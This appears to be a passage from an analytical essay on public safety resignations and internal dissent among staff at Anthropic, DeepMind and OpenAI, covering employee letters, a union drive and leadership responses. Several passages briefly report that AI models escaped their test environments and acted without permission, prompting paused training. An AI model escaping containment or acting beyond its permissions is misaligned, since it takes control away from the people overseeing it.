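Carlini did not say that DeepMind's AI was dangerous, so his departure falls just outside the definition of a public safety resignation. It comes close because research into how models fail is part of making them safe, and Leike had also complained that his employer made such research difficult. If Carlini had not written about his move, it would have appeared only in the figures for researchers going from DeepMind to Anthropic. People without his reputation, or his wish to explain himself, may well have left for similar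 reasons without writing about them.

Carlini had potential funders for a new security nonprofit and briefly considered a university post, but he preferred Anthropic. There he could influence models before their release, he thought he was better at technical work than at advising others, and he could leave after two months without wasting anyone's money. He spent more than 20 hours talking to its staff, from founders to junior researchers, and received assurances that he doubted everyone would get. Even so, he committed to only a year and wrote that he "absolutely" did not trust the company completely. He had provisionally judged Anthropic better than DeepMind for his work, which is a weaker reason to stay than belief in a mission.

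Anthropic's appeal may therefore have given its own worried employees a reason to stay. It may also have drawn worried employees away from DeepMind without a public quarrel.

### Coxon and the limits of selection

Coxon is the hardest case for this explanation, because he had moved from OpenAI to a company he thought more responsible and still left within months. He accepted that competition was real but did not think it justified carrying on, and he told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of China" as well as of OpenAI.

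His case supports one part of the explanation. He left the industry altogether after rejecting the AI company he considered the best. Benton went to METR, and Sharma hoped to write. None of the three moved to another AI company, as someone disillusioned with OpenAI or DeepMind could. Leaving Anthropic over safety may therefore be a bigger step that fewer people take. But those who do have no new AI employer to embarrass, so they should be more likely to speak out than a researcher who moves between rivals. The public record can't confirm this, because it wouldn't include anyone who left Anthropic for a rival over safety and kept quiet.

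Rapid growth has probably made selection less effective. Between the end of 2024 and September 2026, Anthropic grew by more than 200 people a month on average. Most of its early employees had come from the AI safety community, but that community is too small to staff a company of more than 5,000. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Median tenure is about nine months, so many of the colleagues newcomers learn that culture from are new themselves.

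This dilution probably doesn't explain the resignations of 2026, although Schneider's theory would suggest that it does. A recruit who came mainly for the shares is unlikely to give them up over the risk of extinction. Hiring more such people should increase ordinary departures and make safety resignations rarer per employee. Some of those who resigned were also not newcomers. Sharma had joined in 2023 and Zarkesh in October 2024, when Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 staff, and both appear to have cared a great deal about its purpose. A stricter interview would probably not have screened them out, and it might have let in more people like Coxon.

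## Dissent by employees who stay

If Benton is right that many of his former colleagues at Anthropic are "terrified" of what they are building, most of the worried people there have not resigned. The last of the five explanations is that they argue inside the company instead. This can account for few resignations only if employees are able to object to what their own employer does, not just say that AI is dangerous, and if some of them stay because they think objecting might work.

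The difference matters most at Anthropic, whose leaders openly call AI dangerous. In a 2022 internal memo, chief executive Dario Amodei put the chance that AGI would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it at 20–30%, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). An employee who says that AI could kill everyone is therefore agreeing with Amodei, but would be disagreeing with him by arguing that Anthropic should stop building it for that reason.

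### Open talk at Anthropic and its limits

Amodei said in February 2026 that he spent between a third and 40% of his time on Anthropic's culture. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a talk he gives staff every two weeks. He brings a three- or four-page document and speaks for an hour on anything from product strategy to geopolitics. Staff call the talk the Dario Vision Quest, a name he at first resisted. Between talks, he answers employees' questions on Slack. He says he acknowledges problems and can be "entirely unfiltered" with staff because Anthropic tries to hire people it trusts.

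These talks mainly show how freely Amodei speaks to his employees, which is weak evidence of how freely they speak to him. The talks may prevent some resignations, since employees who suspect that the leaders are ignoring the danger can hear that they aren't. But Amodei also wants everyone to have faith that their colleagues are "working for the right reason", which can make doubts about the company's direction sound like doubts about people's motives.

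He accepts that "defensive communication" is often necessary in public. Coxon complained of a similar gap between what senior people said inside the company and what they told the press. Staff get a frank account of the company's problems on the understanding that they keep it confidential. A worried employee may feel better informed, but she can't share much of what she knows if she leaves and wants to explain why.

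The company has also become too large for this kind of conversation. *Mission as Management*, an essay on Anthropic's culture, observes that a chief executive can't keep a company of 25,000 people together with the methods Amodei used at 2,500. Even at 5,300 employees, if he took ten questions at each talk, at most 260 people a year could ask one, about 5% of the staff.

The *Post* interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic and reported that staff treat certain beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans. That belief supports the idea that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever Anthropic does, which is the first step in the usual case for working there. If colleagues regard this as settled, they can argue freely about almost everything else and still never seriously discuss whether the company should exist. A hiring manager jokingly described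 the culture interview to a rejected candidate as "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". Palazzolo, in *The Cult of Anthropic*, also reports that some researchers call the company's staff "cultish". I would not make much of the word, because people say it about many companies with devoted employees.

Some former staff who spoke to *WIRED* in 2026 described open debate at the company, while others said that sharp criticism stayed in private chats. Both accounts could be true if employees argued openly about research and product decisions but shared their doubts about the mission only with friends.

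Vendrov recalls a lunch in Anthropic's early days at which someone said that everyone was there because they were worried about existential risk. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was "really cool". After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on. The dissenter was less worried than the others, so social pressure at Anthropic may have hidden a lack of concern about AI as well as doubts about the company.

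Vendrov told his manager that he wasn't getting to work on projects he believed in. The manager advised him to work longer hours so that he could do those projects as well as the ones the company needed. Vendrov also had a stranger and deeper worry, that AI companies were training their assistants to behave like traumatised bureaucrats because that character was most useful to the powerful. He wrote about it in his journal, and one night at 2 a.m. he messaged someone he had never met and talked it through by phone. This is only one junior employee's memory, but it suggests how some criticism could fail to reach even a company that is responsive to it.

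The clearest example of a serving employee criticising Anthropic itself came from the leader of its societal impacts team. Discussing the company's position on workers displaced by AI, the team leader told *Time* that "we might be speaking out of both sides of our mouths". This goes further than warning about AI in general, because the team leader was accusing the company, on the record, of something close to hypocrisy.

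Tolerating such remarks may also serve the company's interests. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose post appears beside *What could be more topical on the EAF*, argues that Anthropic is under strong pressure to *appear* to follow its employees' values because it needs their loyalty. In the critic's view, staff have real influence over what the leaders say but less over what they do. The critic is openly hostile to Anthropic's leadership, but the argument could hold even if nobody is being dishonest. Talking about safety is much easier for a company than delaying a product, so pressure from staff will tend to change what the company says before it changes what the company does.

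### The replies to Coxon

Two people still at Anthropic publicly backed parts of Coxon's thread soon after he posted it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct" and that he and his colleagues really did believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. Stanciuc also quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic was "trying its best", but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

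Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, said he was posting in a personal capacity. According to Nolan, he wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, and that companies kept building AI systems because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

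Some accounts add a third employee, Joe Benton. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists him among Anthropic's safety researchers and quotes him calling Coxon's account "broadly accurate". But Benton said he had left about two weeks earlier, so his reply doesn't show what current employees can say. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) counts two current employees who agreed with Coxon.

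Two months before Anthropic sold shares, Hubinger, who was responsible for its most important safety problem, said publicly that the company had no plan for solving it. He kept his job. Stanciuc reads Hubinger's reply as honest, and as the other possible response to the argument over which Coxon left. Unlike Coxon, Hubinger had decided that fear of worse competitors was a good enough reason to keep working at Anthropic.

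Their disagreement with the company was narrower than the headlines implied. In the posts that reporters quoted, neither Hubinger nor Marks endorsed Coxon's charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, or his suggestion of a temporary ban on making models more capable. The phrase "trying its best" comes close to contradicting the charge. They mostly confirmed the danger, and Anthropic itself warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus, as Nolan reports. Both men also led teams, so their experience doesn't show whether a junior engineer who wrote the same thing would have been treated the same way.

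Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the day before he told CNN that he mostly agreed with Coxon. In it he shared Coxon's worry about AI that improves itself, "including at Anthropic", but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", and that he and Coxon agreed about the problem but disagreed about who should control the response.

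The first half of that judgement seems right to me, but the second was premature, since paddo published it on the same day as Amodei's remark. By late November even Zarkesh credited Anthropic with delaying a large training run, though its models' recent escapes from their test environments were enough reason for the delay even without Coxon. On the day of the listing Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe, but Anthropic still decides when it is confident.

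A chief executive can weaken criticism by agreeing with it. An employee who is thinking of resigning to alarm the company's leaders learns that they are already alarmed. If she accepts that, she would tell them nothing new by resigning, and she may as well stay. The in-house dissenters Hirschman described were in a similar position. Reporters also have less of a story when the two sides seem to agree.

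A resignation may draw more attention when colleagues who stay publicly agree with it. paddo thinks Coxon's thread spread so widely because people still employed at the AI companies confirmed it, whereas employees had stayed silent after earlier resignations. Lichtenberg attributes the spread more to the public having already turned against the AI industry over data centres and electricity prices. Either way, a politician could dismiss a 27-year-old who had spent four months at Anthropic more easily than the head of its alignment research. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell".

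OpenAI employees have also voiced concerns publicly. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the moment called for "extreme caution", and two safety staff posted, also in a personal capacity, that AI companies should slow down. By September 2026, employees of both companies could voice such concerns and stay. That makes it hard to argue that unusual freedom to speak kept people at Anthropic in 2024 and 2025, unless OpenAI employees were much less free to speak then.

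### Letters and a union at Google

DeepMind's staff have mostly objected to how Google's customers use AI, and they have done so in groups. In August 2024 *Time* reported that nearly 200 of them, about 5% of the workforce, had signed a letter dated 16 May that asked DeepMind's leaders to do three things:

- investigate claims that militaries and weapons makers were using Google's cloud services;
- cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology;
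- set up a body to prevent such use in future.

Three months later, employees told the magazine that they had received no meaningful response.

Google dropped its bans on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. That April, the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 DeepMind employees in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly over that decision and partly over Google's sales to the Israeli military. The figure came from people involved in the union drive, who had an interest in a high number. The newspaper also reported that at least five staff had quit in the previous two months over the same issues.

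Those five matter for the comparison with OpenAI because they left when DeepMind seemed to have almost no public safety resignations, and they objected to how customers would use their employer's AI. Unlike Leike and Kokotajlo, they did not become known by name. They could arguably count as public resignations because a newspaper reported them, but I would treat them as quiet exits that a journalist happened to learn about. There may have been others that went unreported.

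| Date | Who took part | Number | What they wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepMind staff | Nearly 200 | No military use of DeepMind's technology | No meaningful response within three months |
| Spring 2025 | DeepMind staff in London | About 300 | Union membership, to challenge military sales | Military work continued |
| February 2026 | Google and OpenAI staff | At least 300 and 60 | Support for Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms | Both companies made deals with the Pentagon |
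| April 2026 | Google staff | More than 600 | No classified military work | Google signed the contract |
| July 2026 | Staff of several AI companies | 1,100 to 1,300 | Government support for tools to pace AI development | Companies paused some training |

The letter of February 2026 was instead meant to tell employees of rival companies that they were not alone. The Pentagon was pressing several companies at once to accept its terms, and the signatories thought it was exploiting each company's fear that another would give in. In the passage quoted by the blogger Reece, they argued that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

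That is a sensible answer to a real problem. It also addresses the main argument for carrying on at Anthropic, since people who keep working because a competitor would otherwise take over need to know what the competitor's staff would do. But employees could only report their own views, and their managers made the decision. *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns*, a newsletter article, reports the numbers of signatories alongside news of a deal to use OpenAI's models on the department's classified network. Google's contract followed two months later, despite the larger letter in April and Turner's own campaign.

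These protests grew from nearly 200 people to more than 600, although the first letter was confined to DeepMind and the later ones were open to all of Google. None of them won its main demand. Google did drop out of the contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review, so objections of some kind could still affect a decision. But that review was an official process, and no letter is known to have caused it.

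The most effective employee letter at any of these companies came from OpenAI. In November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, which it did within days. The threat was believable because Microsoft had offered them jobs. The staff used their power on behalf of a chief executive whom the board no longer trusted, so strong employee influence doesn't necessarily favour caution. Google's staff had no comparable leverage. Only about 5% of DeepMind's workforce signed a letter in 2024, and most of them plainly intended to stay, which made it much easier for managers to ignore.

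### The July letter

The largest statement came in July 2026, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment. Employees from across the leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Nolan reports more than 1,300 signatories. Lichtenberg, writing a day later in the same magazine, reports more than 1,100, which may be an earlier count.

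Neither source breaks down the number of signatories by company, though both mention senior people from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Anthropic and DeepMind together employed roughly 10,000 people at the time. If every signatory had worked for one of those two, about 13% of their combined staff would have signed. The true share must be lower because people from other companies also signed. The share could still have been large within one company or among its safety researchers.

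It is also doubtful whether the letter was dissent. Anthropic co-founders signed it, as did Pachocki, so many employees who signed were joining their own leaders in a request to somebody else. They did not have to say that their employer was at fault or should slow down alone. The letter is therefore poor evidence that ordinary staff felt free to contradict management, though it is good evidence that many people who stayed were worried. It predates Coxon's thread by weeks, so the concern employees expressed in September was not just a response to the thread.

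Lichtenberg adds a warning about September. Kuran has described the sudden release of hidden doubts, but he and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have also described an *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, and it can make agreement look wider than it is. Employees who thought Coxon was exaggerating had little reason to say so that week, and they may have had even less at a company where a colleague's lack of worry could produce an awkward silence at lunch.

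Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to the July letter, while they investigated the incidents in which their models had acted without permission. But OpenAI said it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August. The letter was the largest show of concern in the industry's history, and an employee could reasonably conclude from its results either that speaking up works a little or that it works far too slowly.

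### Did dissent replace resignation?

Internal dissent and departures both increased in 2026, whereas departures should have fallen if arguing inside were a substitute for leaving. Hundreds of Google's staff signed letters about military work in February and April, and Turner, Liguori and several others left over the same issue. Chughtai, Engels, Benton, Zarkesh and Coxon all left their companies during a period that began around the time of the July letter. Most likely, the same events, such as the Pentagon contract and the models' escapes, gave people more reason both to complain and to leave.

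Dissent may therefore delay resignations for as long as employees have hope. Suppose that 200 employees object to military work, and that ten a year would resign if they saw no prospect of change, but only two a year resign while they think they might win. After two years, four have left and 16 have held off. If management then signs a military contract and half of the 16 resign, eight people leave within a few months. Outsiders would see a sudden revolt, even though no more employees objected than before.

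DeepMind's record fits this pattern fairly well. Staff wrote a letter in 2024 and turned to a union in 2025. After they lost the argument in April 2026, more of them resigned publicly. Turner followed the same course on his own. Five unnamed people reportedly quit in early 2025, which suggests that some had lost hope sooner, when Google dropped its bans. The pattern is harder to find at Anthropic. Its staff started none of the single-employer protests in the table. Its most obvious reversal came in early 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause training under certain conditions, but this did not lead to a visible wave of departures.

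Still, many more people protested than left. If ten employees resigned over Google's military work in 2026, 60 people signed the April letter for every one who resigned. Some signatories who stayed may have done so because they could protest, but others surely stayed for the salary, or because they cared enough to sign a letter and no more. The number of signatures doesn't show how many stayed for each reason. A better test would be to ask signatories, soon after a letter fails, whether they had considered leaving and what had stopped them.

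Open dissent by serving employees is good evidence that these companies didn't silence everyone, but much weaker evidence that nobody held back. Reporters look for striking statements from named insiders, and two such statements from a company of 5,300 reveal little about the rest. People who speak anonymously are a selected group too, because those with complaints have more reason to talk to a journalist. One employee who left Anthropic in 2026 spoke to the *Post* only anonymously, as others did, to avoid retaliation from the company. The *Post*'s extract doesn't specify what retaliation they feared, and Anthropic had promised two years earlier not to use non-disparagement clauses against people who raised safety concerns. If former employees still fear speaking under their own names, current employees, who depend on the company for their salary and unvested shares, probably hold back more.
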